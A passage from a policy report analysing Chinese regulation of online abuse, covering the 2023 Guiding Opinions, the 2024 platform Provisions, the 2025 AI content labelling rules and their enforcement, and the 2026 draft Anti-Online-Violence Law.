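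- The offender insults or defames several people, or does so repeatedly.
- The offender organises or directs others to spread insults or defamation in bulk on several platforms.

A general clause covers other serious cases. The second situation closely follows the Hangzhou parcel case, in which two men invented an affair between a courier and a woman they did not know. Li Wenfeng, an official of the top prosecution office, confirmed in the official transcript that the drafters had drawn on the case. Li said that one Weibo topic about the woman's failure to find work had reached 470 million views, and that the public felt unsafe because the men had chosen their victim at random.

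The first situation is an improvement for the relatives of someone who has died, because the 2013 judicial interpretation had made a suicide a ground for conviction but not clearly one for public prosecution. However, all four situations also require a "vile social impact", and the text does not explain how to measure it. National publicity is the easiest evidence of such an impact, so a person driven to despair by a few dozen classmates or colleagues may find it harder to get a public prosecution than someone whose case is already famous.

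Article 13 covers how cases move between private and public prosecution. If a victim has brought a private prosecution and the court finds a serious danger to social order, the court must send the case to the police. Once the police have opened an investigation, the court can ask the victim to withdraw a parallel private prosecution, refuse to accept it, or end it if it has begun. The victim may then take part in the public case. If the police think someone has committed a crime but the conditions for public prosecution are not met, they may tell the victim to bring a private prosecution.

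Victims who seek a private prosecution can get more help than before. When a court asks the police for help with evidence, Article 11 of the Guiding Opinions requires the police to promptly identify the people responsible and gather evidence of how far the material spread and its effects. Platforms must give the police technical support. If the evidence meets the conditions for a private prosecution, the court must accept the case. If the police cannot obtain the evidence, they must explain why in writing.

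Deng Zihua, who writes a public account on criminal law, considered these procedural changes the most valuable part of the draft, according to China Policy's *Less cyber violence or less public opinion supervision*. They address the practical reason private prosecutions fail. But the victim must still file first and persuade a judge that the evidence is hard to obtain, often while the abuse continues.

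The provisions on civil remedies add less. Article 15 largely repeats the Civil Code's rule on personality-rights injunctions and leaves judges free to refuse them. Zhu Wei, the communications law specialist who had complained that courts would not grant them, hoped the draft would "awaken" the rule, Xinmin Weekly reported. Article 16 allows prosecutors to bring public-interest lawsuits over online violence, including against a platform whose neglect lets illegal content spread widely and harms the public interest.

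Because damage to a reputation can outlast the abuse, Article 17 requires the authorities to publish the progress of cases and the true facts when a false story has spread widely. Zeng Chi, a researcher at Renmin University, told Xinmin Weekly that corrections often fail because some people go online for a story rather than the truth, and those who see a correction may have little reason to share it. Zeng suggested that platforms send corrections directly to everyone who had read the rumour and keep rumours off their trending lists.

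### How often the authorities acted

Officials at the September 2023 press conference cited figures from the top prosecution office. Prosecutors across China had charged 415 people with insult or defamation since 2019 and approved 213 arrests for those offences. That is roughly 90 people charged a year in a country with about a billion internet users. Over the same period, prosecutors had charged more than 36,000 people with infringing citizens' personal information and approved more than 15,000 arrests. They had also handled more than 10,000 public-interest cases on personal information by June 2023.

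The personal information figures are a poor measure of online violence. The offence covers anyone who illegally obtains, sells or provides personal data, including people who sell phone numbers to telemarketers. The officials did not say how many cases involved an online attack. The insult and defamation figures also omit some attempts to punish abuse because they exclude private prosecutions.

Sun Ping of the police ministry gave figures specifically for online violence in the same transcript. In their summer 2023 campaign, the police caught 35 criminal suspects, imposed administrative penalties on 57 people and "criticised and educated" another 472. About five in six therefore received no formal penalty. The police also investigated the attacks on the Wuhan mother and a case in Wuxi in which a person surnamed Zhang hired paid posters to attack someone.

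All these totals predate the Guiding Opinions or coincide with their release, so they are not evidence of whether the Opinions changed anything. They do explain why officials thought the law was failing victims.

Online violence is hard to punish partly because few people in a crowd have individually done much. Article 8 directs the authorities to correct the "mistaken tendency" not to punish a crowd, and to focus on repeat offenders and people who start, organise or maliciously fan attacks. Li Bencan, a law professor at Wuhan University, supported that focus in *网络暴力犯罪处罚范围的教义学建构* (2025). Li considered whether courts could treat online violence as a "cumulative offence", a crime in which each contribution is small but the total does great damage. Li argued that the idea suits threats to shared interests, such as human survival or a working economy, but that online violence mainly harms individuals.

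But Li did not want courts to ignore ordinary participants. Chinese criminal law sometimes adds up the sums involved in repeated offences to decide whether they amount to a crime, and Li proposed adding up each participant's contributions in a similar way. This could catch someone who posts a hundred insults, but someone who writes a single line would probably still escape. One attack may involve thousands of such people, and it is not obvious that criminal courts should handle them.

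### The clause on generative AI

Article 8 of the Guiding Opinions also lists five circumstances that call for heavier punishment. The first three are attacking minors or disabled people, using paid posters or other recruits, and inventing sexual stories to attack someone's dignity. The fourth is "using 'deep synthesis' and other generative AI technologies to publish illegal information". The fifth applies when a network service provider starts or organises the attack.

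In Chinese criminal law, heavier punishment means a sentence towards the upper end of the range the statute allows. A court that convicts someone of insult for posting a sexual deepfake still cannot sentence them to more than three years. Article 8 also covers administrative violations, so the police must take the use of AI into account when they choose a penalty for a less serious case. Using AI is not an offence in itself, so the clause has no effect on material that is unkind but breaks no law.

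The draft described the content it covered more broadly. *China's top court releases guideline against cyberbullying* (Cao 2023), a China Daily article, describes a clause covering "illegal or harmful information" that people posted using tools like deep synthesis and that violated public order or morality. The final text omits harmful information and the reference to morals. The change gives defendants a clearer limit, because Chinese internet rules treat "harmful" or "undesirable" content as a separate and much vaguer category than illegal content.

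The final text also mentions generative AI, which does not appear in Cao's account of the draft clause. The drafters may simply have updated their vocabulary, since the Interim Measures on generative AI services took effect between the two versions. The final clause classes deep synthesis as a form of generative AI, although the 2022 Provisions also use "deep synthesis" for tools that alter existing material. The mismatch probably makes little practical difference. Because the clause names deep synthesis expressly, someone who swaps a victim's face into a real video would have trouble arguing that the clause does not apply.

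The clause applies to the person who publishes the material and does not mention the company that supplied the tool. The authorities must also establish that the offender used AI, which may be hard if the offender deleted the original file. The use of AI is also an imperfect guide to harm. The crude anime pictures that Sun made of Cheng in the photography group deceived nobody, while a woman in Hangzhou lost her job because of a fake chat that a stranger typed by hand. A judge can weigh the damage in both cases, but the clause would cover only the pictures.

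### Harsh criticism and the fear of chilled speech

Some members of the public worried that the proposed tougher punishment might deter people from speaking freely. The main official answer is Article 10 of the Guiding Opinions, which protects two kinds of speech. People who report crimes or misconduct online do not commit defamation unless they deliberately invent facts or spread facts they know to be invented. People who comment on or criticise someone's words or conduct do not commit insult, even if their views are somewhat one-sided and their language somewhat extreme, unless they resort to wanton abuse or malicious disparagement.

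The draft had almost the same protection. Xinmin Weekly read it as a reminder to the authorities to be more tolerant of borderline remarks and of people who go along with a crowd. Zheng Jingjing told the magazine that courts should also consider whether a speaker had intended harm. At the press conference, Zhou Jiahai argued that the Guiding Opinions also made the limits clear to ordinary users by matching acts to offences.

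The rule on reporting misconduct is fairly precise. A person who passes on a false accusation against an official, believing it to be true, should be safe from a defamation conviction, because prosecutors would have to prove that the person knew it was false. The rule on criticism leaves more to judgement, since an angry critic and an abusive one may use the same words.

Lyu Fangzhi, a lawyer in Hunan, doubted that wording was the real issue. China Policy reported Lyu's warning that unless something restrained official power, the punishments would fall mainly on citizens who criticised government officials. Lyu said the same had happened after the 2013 judicial interpretation on online defamation. The Guiding Opinions give the police more grounds for opening a defamation case themselves, and an embarrassed local official could readily invoke the "social order" test. Article 14 has prosecutors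 and higher-level police supervise how local police open cases, which could correct an abuse but relies on other parts of the same state. Lyu offered a prediction rather than evidence about the new document, and the officials' figures do not separate attacks on private people from criticism of officials.

Article 10 limits only what counts as an administrative violation or a crime of insult or defamation. It does not prevent a platform from deleting a harsh comment, and most users are far more likely to lose a post than to face a judge. A company that faces punishment for leaving abuse online, but none for deleting too much, has a reason to delete. Li Bencan had the risk of excessive deletion in mind when arguing that platforms should be liable for failing to act only where action is necessary, possible and reasonable to expect.

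### The 2024 Provisions

The CAC published a draft of its own rules in July 2023, before the Guiding Opinions were finalized. It issued the final Provisions with the police ministry, the culture and tourism ministry and the broadcasting regulator. The Provisions date from 12 June 2024 and took effect on 1 August, according to China Justice Observer's *China Issues New Regulations to Combat Cyber Violence* (2024). The agencies published them on 14 June.

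The 34 articles apply to "online violence information". *Regulation to target online insults, rumors* (Cao, 2024) reports that the term includes insults, rumours, defamation, discrimination, invasion of privacy, belittling and intimidation. The information must target individuals, so a campaign against a company or a charity is not covered. The 2026 draft law would extend protection to organisations and cover harassing conduct as well as content.

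The definition is wider than the criminal law in that it covers content that is harmful but not illegal, a category that was removed from the AI clause of the Guiding Opinions. A string of belittling comments may count as online violence information on a platform even if a court would consider it lawful criticism.

Platforms have duties at several points:

- **Before an attack.** They must check users' real identities, refuse service to people who do not provide them and manage account information to prevent impersonation, as Digital Policy Alert's *Promulgated CAC Regulations on the Governance of Online Violence Information* records. They must also build libraries of the typical features of online violence and of sample cases, along with models that warn them when an attack may be forming.
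- **During an attack.** A platform that finds such information must immediately stop transmitting it, using measures such as removal, blocking or disabling links. It must also report serious cases to the police as quickly as it can, according to Cao (2024), in *New regulation requires internet service providers to take urgent measures against cyberbullying*.
- **For the person under attack.** A platform must let users limit private messages to friends or refuse them altogether, and must provide a quick way to collect evidence, Xinhua's *China to enforce cyber abuse regulations* (2024) reported. It is only encouraged to offer automatic message filters and lists of blocked keywords.

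The Civil Code's notice procedure handles one post at a time. The warning models address this weakness by trying to detect an attack as it develops, so they can take account of the number of posts, which matters more to the victim than any single insult. Whether they work depends on the threshold the company sets, because a low one will also catch heated arguments about football, while a high one may not trigger a warning until thousands of people have joined in.

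The evidence tool should help victims who want to bring a private prosecution, because posts can disappear before anyone has saved them. The message settings stop strangers from reaching a victim's inbox, but their help is more limited because the victim has to turn them on and attackers can still post in public.

The Provisions seem to mention AI mainly as a moderation tool, which platforms must combine with human review to detect abuse. The definition of online violence depends on what the information contains and whom it targets, so it covers a generated video that humiliates someone on the same terms as a typed insult, and platforms must remove both. None of the duties listed above requires a platform to find out whether AI produced the material or to trace the tool that made it.

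The legal scholar Liu Deliang told Red Star News, a Chinese news outlet, that the detailed platform duties were the best part of the Provisions (Fu and Liu, 2024). The Cybersecurity Law, the Civil Code and several other laws already dealt with online abuse, but Liu Deliang found them too general to apply easily. In 2009, when lawmakers were drafting the Tort Liability Law, he had proposed requiring platforms to act against obviously unlawful content.

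The penalties are less specific than the duties. They mostly refer to other laws and State Council regulations, because departmental rules have limited power to set penalties. A company that removes illegal content on request but never builds a useful warning model therefore faces a much lower risk of punishment than one that leaves the content online.

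## AI content labels and wider internet legislation, 2025 to mid-2026

The deep synthesis Provisions required companies to mark synthetic content but did not specify how large a mark had to be, what a hidden one had to contain, or what a platform should do with a video made on another company's software. The Labelling Measures (人工智能生成合成内容标识办法) fill these gaps. The CAC issued them in March 2025 with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, and they took effect on 1 September 2025. The technical detail is in a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), which took effect the same day.

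The Cyberspace Administration of China called the Measures a normative document (规范性文件) in an official question-and-answer text. They therefore create no penalties, and under Article 13 violations are punishable under other laws and rules.

### What the labels contain

An explicit label is one that people can see or hear. The service that generates the content must add one when the content could mislead the public. This covers realistic faces, imitated voices and the other cases in Article 17 of the deep synthesis Provisions. A written label must contain "AI" or the Chinese term for it, and a word for "generated" or "synthetic". The standard sets the label's form for each medium.

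| Content | Form of label | Position | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small corner mark containing "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point in between | Legible type and colour |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Letters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken notice or a rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point in between | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
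| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frames, optionally repeated later | Letters at least 5% of the shortest side, for at least two seconds |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening view | Letters at least 5% of the shortest side |

The audio rhythm is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". On a phone video 1,080 pixels wide, the letters must be at least 54 pixels high. A two-second label is easy to miss in a one-minute clip, but the Measures also require a prominent notice around the playback area.

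An implicit label is a record in the file's metadata, the descriptive data that travels inside a file. The service must add it to generated files even if nobody could mistake the content for real. The record has the name "AIGC" and contains these fields:

- "Label" has the value 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be and 3 if a platform suspects that it is.
- "ContentProducer" and "ProduceID" hold the name or code of the generating service and its unique number for the item.
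- "ContentPropagator" and "PropagateID" hold the same details for the platform that distributes the item.
- Two reserved fields can hold security information, such as a digital signature that helps to reveal tampering.

The record has no field for the user. It identifies a company, so anyone who wants to know who made the video must obtain that company's records.

The Measures encourage but do not require digital watermarks, which are signals hidden in the picture or sound itself. Hidden labels in text are also optional. The Cyberspace Administration of China said both were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. So if someone has a chatbot write 200 insulting comments and pastes them into a comment section, the text does not have to carry a hidden label.

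The standard also left companies to work out how to store the record in different file types. In August 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee adopted a guide for image files, including JPEG, PNG and GIF, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### One video, from the app to the platform

Suppose a man uses a Chinese video app to put a former classmate's face on a dancer. The app places the words "AI-generated" in a corner of the opening frames and must keep them in any file he downloads. It also writes the hidden record, which contains the value 1, the app's name and the app's number for the video. The platform fields repeat the app's details until a platform distributes the video.

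He then uploads the file to a short-video platform, which must check the metadata. Under Article 6 of the Measures, what the platform tells viewers depends on what it finds:

- If the hidden record says that the content is AI-generated, the platform must say so in a prominent notice beside the video.
- If there is no hidden record but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, the notice says that it may be.
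- If there is neither a record nor a declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI, the notice says that the platform suspects AI generation.

A user's own admission that content is AI-generated leads only to a "may be" label, which is a little odd because people rarely have much reason to make that claim falsely. The drafters evidently trusted a machine-readable record more than a person's word. In all three cases, the platform must also write its finding, its name and its own number for the item into the metadata, so even a file uploaded without a record should then have one.

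If the police investigate the dancing video, they can take its production number to the app company, which should have verified the man's identity under the deep synthesis Provisions. They may learn less about where the video went, because the standard allows only one hidden record per file and a second platform presumably overwrites the first platform's details.

Article 10 also requires users to declare AI-generated content when they publish it and to use the platform's labelling function. It bans maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, and supplying others with tools or services for doing so. Nobody may use improper labelling to harm another person's rights, which could cover someone who marks a genuine recording as AI-generated to make its owner look like a liar.

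Under Article 9, a service may supply a file with no visible label only if the user requests it, the user agreement sets out the user's labelling duties, and the service keeps records of the recipient for at least six months. The file must keep its hidden label, and the user must still declare that the content is AI-generated when publishing it. Before listing an app, app stores must ask whether it generates content with AI and, if so, check its labelling materials.

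### Missing labels and mistaken ones

In the first four months, major AI services such as Doubao, DeepSeek and Qwen attached these labels to more than 150 billion pieces of content, according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). Leading social platforms put notices on more than 220 million items. The ratio of the second figure to the first, about 0.15%, is not a compliance rate, because most AI-generated content never reaches a social platform.

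Neither figure measures how much content went unlabelled. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a newsletter article by ocpl on the first ten months of enforcement, is the most useful account of this. It reports that a ChinaTalk researcher found many unlabelled AI videos on the social platform Rednote (Xiaohongshu) in February 2026. In early June, ocpl found more on Rednote and in WeChat's video channels. These informal searches show that unlabelled videos were easy to find, but not what share of the total they made up.

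The hidden record is easily lost. A screenshot, a change of file format or a re-export from editing software can remove it, according to ocpl, as can moving a file between platforms. People also remove labels on purpose. Xinhua found basic removal tools on sale for 9.9 yuan and custom services for thousands, all openly advertised although Article 10 bans the trade. Shen Yulin, deputy director of a provincial computing centre in Gansu, told the agency that platforms differ in their standards and detection ability, so content that one platform would label may get past another after a simple change of format.

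Some AI companies make money from users who want to avoid labels. According to ocpl, ByteDance's image and video service Jimeng puts a visible watermark on free users' output but lets paying users omit it. Article 9 can permit this, but the people who pay to avoid the watermark include those with the strongest reasons to hide how they made the content.

If both labels are gone and the user doesn't disclose that the content is AI-generated, the platform has to recognise it by its appearance. Detection software is weak on the images that matter most to victims of abuse, such as face swaps, in which AI alters part of a real picture. ocpl cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but only 55% on partly altered ones. Other detectors lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from unfamiliar models, and compression reduced accuracy further.

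A controlled test outside China gives a better measure of how labels survive an upload. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten popular AI tools to generate photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. On 21 September 2026 they uploaded all 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and only the videos to YouTube. Fifteen of the files contained machine-readable signs of AI. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. TikTok, owned by ByteDance, labelled 10 of 17. The platforms labelled only one of the seven uploads from Kling, a generator made by the Chinese company Kuaishou, although Kling's files carried metadata and a visible watermark.

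Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts and found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals. The marks that survived were mainly those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could read. The Labelling Measures do not govern these platforms, and Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, may do better. But the test used files that nobody had tried to disguise. A system that relies on metadata has trouble even when users do nothing to evade it, unless every platform that handles a file reads and preserves its metadata.

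Platforms also put AI labels on human work. Jiemian's *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate* reports complaints from creators that platforms mistook their original paintings, articles and videos for AI output and then limited their reach or removed them. Some digital artists now livestream themselves at work to prove they made their pictures, according to ocpl. Tang's dispute before the Beijing Internet Court arose from the same problem. The error could be especially harmful in an abuse case. If a victim posts genuine screenshots of threats and the platform marks them as suspected AI, the people who sent the threats can use the label to deny sending them.

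The rules set no required detection rate, so a platform that misses half of all unlabelled fakes breaches no numerical target, even though the standard specifies the height of a label's letters to within a percentage point. ocpl identifies the lack of a binding measure of platform performance as a basic gap in the system.

### Campaigns and penalties

The CAC has enforced the rules largely through campaigns, in which local offices and platforms concentrate on one type of problem for a few months. A campaign against AI misuse began in April 2025, before the Measures took effect. Its targets included missing labels, as well as deepfakes and cloned voices that infringed people's rights, according to *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025). In Shanghai, the regulator also targeted tools that "undress" a person in a photograph with one click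 (TechNode, 2025).

In February 2026 the authorities announced the results of a drive specifically against unlabelled AI content (TechNode, 2026). Another four-month campaign followed that spring, and its targets included disinformation and violations of minors' rights, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China reported the results of the campaign's two phases in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) and *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

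| Campaign | Accounts penalised | Items removed | AI products, websites or apps dealt with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI misuse 2025, first phase | Over 3,700 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,500 | Jiang |
| Unlabelled AI content, announced February 2026 | 13,421 | Over 543,000 | No figure | TechNode |
| AI misuse 2026, first phase | Over 26,000 | Over 6 million | Over 14,000 | Cyberspace Administration of China |
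| AI misuse 2026, second phase | Over 49,000 | Over 5.61 million | Over 2,400 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

The increase from 2025 to 2026 could mean more violations, more enforcement or a different way of counting. Counting was already inconsistent in 2025. The national total was 960,000 items, but platforms in Zhejiang province alone reported blocking or clearing more than 25.5 million items and user queries, Jiang notes. A special channel in Beijing for reporting AI misuse had handled 26 reports. Nearly all of the activity seems to have come from filters and inspections rather than public complaints.

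These totals also cover much more than abuse of individuals. In the second phase of the 2026 campaign, the Cyberspace Administration of China listed accounts that had rewritten classic novels with AI, faked disaster scenes and published violent cartoons for children. Two groups of cases come closer to online violence. Some accounts had swapped faces and voices to put public figures into vulgar dances and kissing scenes for use in marketing. Others had promoted software that runs social media accounts automatically, posting and commenting as if a person were running them.

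Such software can create an online mob made up entirely of automated accounts. Rednote alone dealt with more than 800,000 AI-run accounts between January and April 2026, according to ocpl. That figure covers automated accounts of every kind, most of which may have been selling things rather than attacking anyone.

Companies have faced milder consequences than these numbers suggest. In April 2026 the CAC announced action against three ByteDance services for failing to label AI content properly. Invezz's *China flags ByteDance platforms over AI content labelling violations* (2026) named them as the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the Jimeng website. The authorities questioned the companies, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the individuals responsible. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) mentions no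 fine. The CAC relied on the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI Measures and the Labelling Measures, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026). Experts consulted by Xinhua that February had already said penalties for labelling violations needed to be clearer.

Individual publishers are easier to punish because a platform can suspend their accounts. In May 2026 the CAC reported penalties against more than 98,000 accounts that published news and commentary. *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (Li, 2026) lists missing AI labels among the grounds, along with unsourced news and staged scenes passed off as real. One unlabelled video showed dogs cooking. The regulator was also preparing to make labelling a compulsory step in publishing a short video. MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels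 for short videos across platforms* describes a national campaign to standardise these labels after a pilot with 12 companies, including Douyin and Kuaishou.

### What a label can do for someone under attack

A label helps most when the harm comes from people believing a fake. If the two men in the Hangzhou parcel case had made a fake video with a tool that labels its output, the label might have stopped some viewers from sharing it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels make people think a post is less accurate but have limited effects beyond that.

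However, Rijsbosch and colleagues point to studies in which labelling some content made people more inclined to believe misleading AI content that had no label. If an attacker strips the label from a fake video, viewers who expect fakes to be labelled could assume it is real, and the victim may be worse off than before the rules existed.

A hidden label with the value 1 and a production number would also be strong evidence that an offender used AI, which the 2023 Guiding Opinions treat as a reason for heavier punishment. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University told Xinhua that in one cross-border investigation into AI-generated fake news, the time needed to trace responsibility had fallen from an average of 72 hours to 12. But a private person who complains about a sexual image cannot count on the same effort from the police, and the hidden label shows only which app made the picture, not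 who used it.

A label does almost nothing against humiliating content that nobody mistakes for real, such as Sun's pictures of Cheng, and it doesn't remove an image or slow its spread. A platform can comply fully with the Labelling Measures by putting a clear notice beside a degrading deepfake. Its duty to take the deepfake down comes from other rules, chiefly the 2020 content rules, the Civil Code and the 2024 Provisions on online violence.

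Other technical tools may help victims more than labels do. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that Douyin, Weibo, Bilibili and other platforms expanded their libraries of faces and voiceprints during the second phase of the 2026 campaign to detect impersonation. Face matching can catch a fake even after someone has removed every label. But it works only for people whose faces are in the library, and actors are far more likely to be included than schoolteachers.

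### Wider internet legislation before the draft

While the CAC was enforcing the labelling rules, lawmakers and ministries were working on broader legislation that partly concerns online abuse. The NPC Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A new Article 20, the law's first provision on AI, directs the state to support research and computing infrastructure and to improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. A victim of a deepfake could not base a claim on it.

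The amended law's fines relate more directly to abuse. The maximum fine for a platform that fails to remove banned information rose from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan, though the new maximum applies only when the consequences are especially serious. The higher fines also apply through the CAC's rules on content, generative AI and labelling, but not to every breach of them. For example, they cover a platform's failure to remove a defamatory deepfake, which is banned information, but not a missing label on a harmless video.

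A draft cybercrime law followed in January 2026. Its duties concerning AI-generated rumours apply to some online violence, since a false story about a private person's sex life or honesty is both a rumour and an attack on them. Human Rights Watch criticised the draft. Officials could also target their critics through duties to suppress rumours, as the lawyer Lyu Fangzhi feared they would through the Guiding Opinions.

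The rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, address harm that an AI product does to its own user. They cover chatbots and companions that imitate a human personality and form an emotional connection with the user. The December 2025 draft barred such services from encouraging suicide or self-harm, and from damaging a user's dignity or mental health through verbal abuse or emotional manipulation. Someone whose name and photographs other people turn into a companion, as happened to the celebrity surnamed He, still depends mainly on personality rights.

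## The July 2026 draft: definition, duties, remedies and penalties

The draft Anti-Online-Violence Law brings together in one statute measures previously spread across criminal guidance, the Civil Code and departmental rules. Platforms get the most space, with their own chapter of 12 articles, as Caixin pointed out in *反网暴立法征求意见 明确大型平台特殊义务* (2026). Many of their duties carry over from the 2024 Provisions. The draft differs more from the Provisions in whom it protects, the role it gives courts and police, and the size of the fines it allows.

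### What counts as online violence

Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's draft covers concentrated or sustained online activity that infringes the reputation, honour, privacy, likeness, personal information or similar rights of a person or organisation. The activity must also belong to one of four groups:

- concentrated publication of insults, rumours, threats, discriminatory content, or content that incites hatred or stirs up antagonism, all of which the draft calls "online violence information"
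- illegal and concentrated publication of someone's personal information
- sustained online intimidation or harassment
- other online violence that infringes lawful rights

Article 2 gives no number of posts, people or days that would make an attack "concentrated". Yin Bo, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the business news outlet Yicai that the word should not be read too strictly, because online violence can also build up from small, scattered acts over a long period (*反网络暴力法征求意见，要求平台建立网暴监测识别机制*, 2026). Suppose a man posts one insult about his former girlfriend every week for a year. The article's general wording covers sustained conduct, but its group for insults requires concentration. A court could treat the posts as harassment or use the catch-all group, though the woman would have to argue for either reading.

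The requirement suits doxing even less well, because a single post with a home address can bring strangers to the door. However, Article 31 bans the illegal use of personal information for online violence even when the information is already public, so an attacker cannot excuse the post by saying that the victim once published the address herself.

Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended the phrase "concentrated or sustained" in *为网暴“划红线” 首部专门性法律将填补哪些治理空白？* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV. Zhi described it as an attempt at a quantitative standard that leaves out isolated incidents, and said it helps to balance the punishment of abuse against free expression and public scrutiny. The phrase should protect someone who loses their temper once, but it is only loosely quantitative because it gives no figures.

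The draft also protects organisations, which the 2024 Provisions do not. The July 2023 draft of those Provisions already referred to abuse against "an individual", according to Xinhua's *China mulls new rules to address cyber violence, bullying* (2023). Yicai reported that scholars had disagreed about extending protection to organisations. Yin supports it because online attacks on companies and social organisations have become common and can do serious economic and social damage. Yin suggests that later rules set separate standards for organisations.

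Those separate standards would matter a great deal because a company facing hundreds of angry customers has the money and the lawyers to present their complaints as an attack. Under Article 18, any user suffering online violence, including a company with an account, can demand that a platform remove it. The customers' main protection is that online violence must infringe a lawful right, and an accurate complaint about a faulty product normally does not.

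### Attacks from abroad

Article 3 applies the law to online violence committed within China and makes organisations and individuals abroad liable for online violence aimed at China. Kenneth Zhou, a partner at the law firm JunHe, compared this with the reach of China's data protection laws in an article published by Conventus Law (2026). He argued that social media, gaming and content companies that serve Chinese users from abroad can no longer assume that having no Chinese entity keeps them out of reach.

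The wording supports that reading only in part. Article 3 refers to those who commit online violence, not to those who host it. The January 2026 draft cybercrime law, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026), is more explicit. Its Article 2 names overseas organisations and individuals that provide services to users in China. To hold a foreign platform liable for its users' abuse under the online violence draft, the authorities would probably have to combine Article 3 with the ban on knowingly helping attackers or the rule on joint liability.

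Article 3 also contains no sanction of its own. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, the police ministry can in some cases freeze the assets of overseas parties whose actions have grave consequences, as Laney Zhang of the Law Library of Congress explained in *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026). But that power concerns threats to cybersecurity, and it is not clear that an insult counts as one. In practice, someone in Toronto who abuses a stranger in Shanghai online faces little risk unless they own property in China or plan to travel there.

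The same wording could reach critics of the government who live abroad. In March, four months before the draft on online violence appeared, Human Rights Watch's *China cybercrime bill entrenches censorship surveillance* (2026) called the cybercrime bill's reach beyond China's borders "problematic". That bill gives the authorities much wider powers than the draft does, including the power to bar people from leaving the country, but a similar worry applies to the draft. An exile's weekly posts about the same local official would be sustained, and the official could call them harassment.

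### Real names and early warnings

Article 12 requires platforms to obtain users' real identities before letting them post or send messages, and to refuse service to anyone who withholds theirs. The 2024 Provisions contain the same duty. The first paragraph of Article 13 carries over the Provisions' feature libraries, warning models and mix of AI and human review. A separate paragraph deals with attacks that use AI-generated material.

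Once a platform finds a risk of online violence, the second paragraph of Article 13 requires it to:

- stop recommending the material through its algorithms
- promptly re-check the real identity of "abnormal accounts", through the national online identity service, a state-run system for confirming who a user is, or by other means
- warn users about risky behaviour, limit traffic and suspend posting, or take similar measures
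- put a visible risk label on the material and ask users to stay civil
- report to the authorities if views, searches, comments or complaints rise sharply

These steps can slow an attack before anyone has judged whether a particular post is unlawful. Yin told Yicai that online violence is more than the sum of users' comments, because a platform's recommendations and traffic incentives can amplify it. Recommendation software normally shows a story to more people when interest in it jumps, so turning it off may help a woman whose name is suddenly spreading online more than deleting any one post would.

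However, a justified public outcry produces much the same traffic. If a thousand people accuse a hospital of covering up a patient's death, and some of them swear at its director, the platform may see a risk of online violence. It would then have to limit the story's spread and tell the authorities that public anger was growing. The duty applies as soon as there is a risk, even if nobody has established that the accusation is false.

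Although the platform already has a name on file, repeating the identity check can show whether the person using an account is the person who registered it. This helps against attackers who buy or rent accounts in bulk. Article 31 bans the use of fake, bulk-registered or illegally traded accounts for online violence. But the draft does not define an abnormal account, and a sudden burst of posts on one subject is typical of both hired attackers and people who are upset.

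Yalkun Uluyol, a China researcher at Human Rights Watch, said the cybercrime bill would "further undermine online anonymity" and chill free speech. The same argument applies to the identity check in Article 13. A user who has to verify their identity while arguing about a local official may well stop posting, even if their posts were lawful. USITO, a technology trade group, invited comments on identity verification and other obligations in *CAC Released Anti-Cyberviolence Law (Draft for Comments)* (2026), without taking a position.

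The case for real names is that victims need to know who their attackers are to sue them. Zhou Jiahai, who now heads the research office of the top court, has said that victims struggle to trace how abuse spread and sometimes cannot identify their attackers, Yicai reported. But Articles 12 and 13 give the name to the platform, so victims must still go through a court or the police to get it.

### Protection, removal and appeals

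Under Article 14, platforms must let users block strangers or particular accounts, and let them stop others from reposting or commenting on their posts. If a user is at risk, the platform must prominently warn them and explain these settings. If the target is a minor, an older person or a disabled person, or if the attack could lead to physical harm or loss of property, the platform must also offer guidance, help turn the settings on, and report to the CAC and the police.

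Help with the settings is useful because a frightened teenager may not think to look for them. But the settings cover only the user's own account, so they would not have helped the woman in the Hangzhou parcel case. People spread the fake story about her in chat groups and posts she did not control.

Article 16 requires a platform that finds online violence information to stop transmitting it at once. The platform's options include deleting the material, restricting the account's functions or earnings, and closing the account. It must also keep records and report to the authorities. If an account organised or incited the attack, or used it for marketing, the platform must take measures such as blacklisting the account and barring its owner from registering again. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, cited this ban to CCTV as an example of the draft's tougher duties. Zhao said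 the aim was to stop platforms from complying only on paper, or from using weak technology or too much content as an excuse. Article 16 does not make one platform's ban binding on another, so an attacker may still be able to move to a different app.

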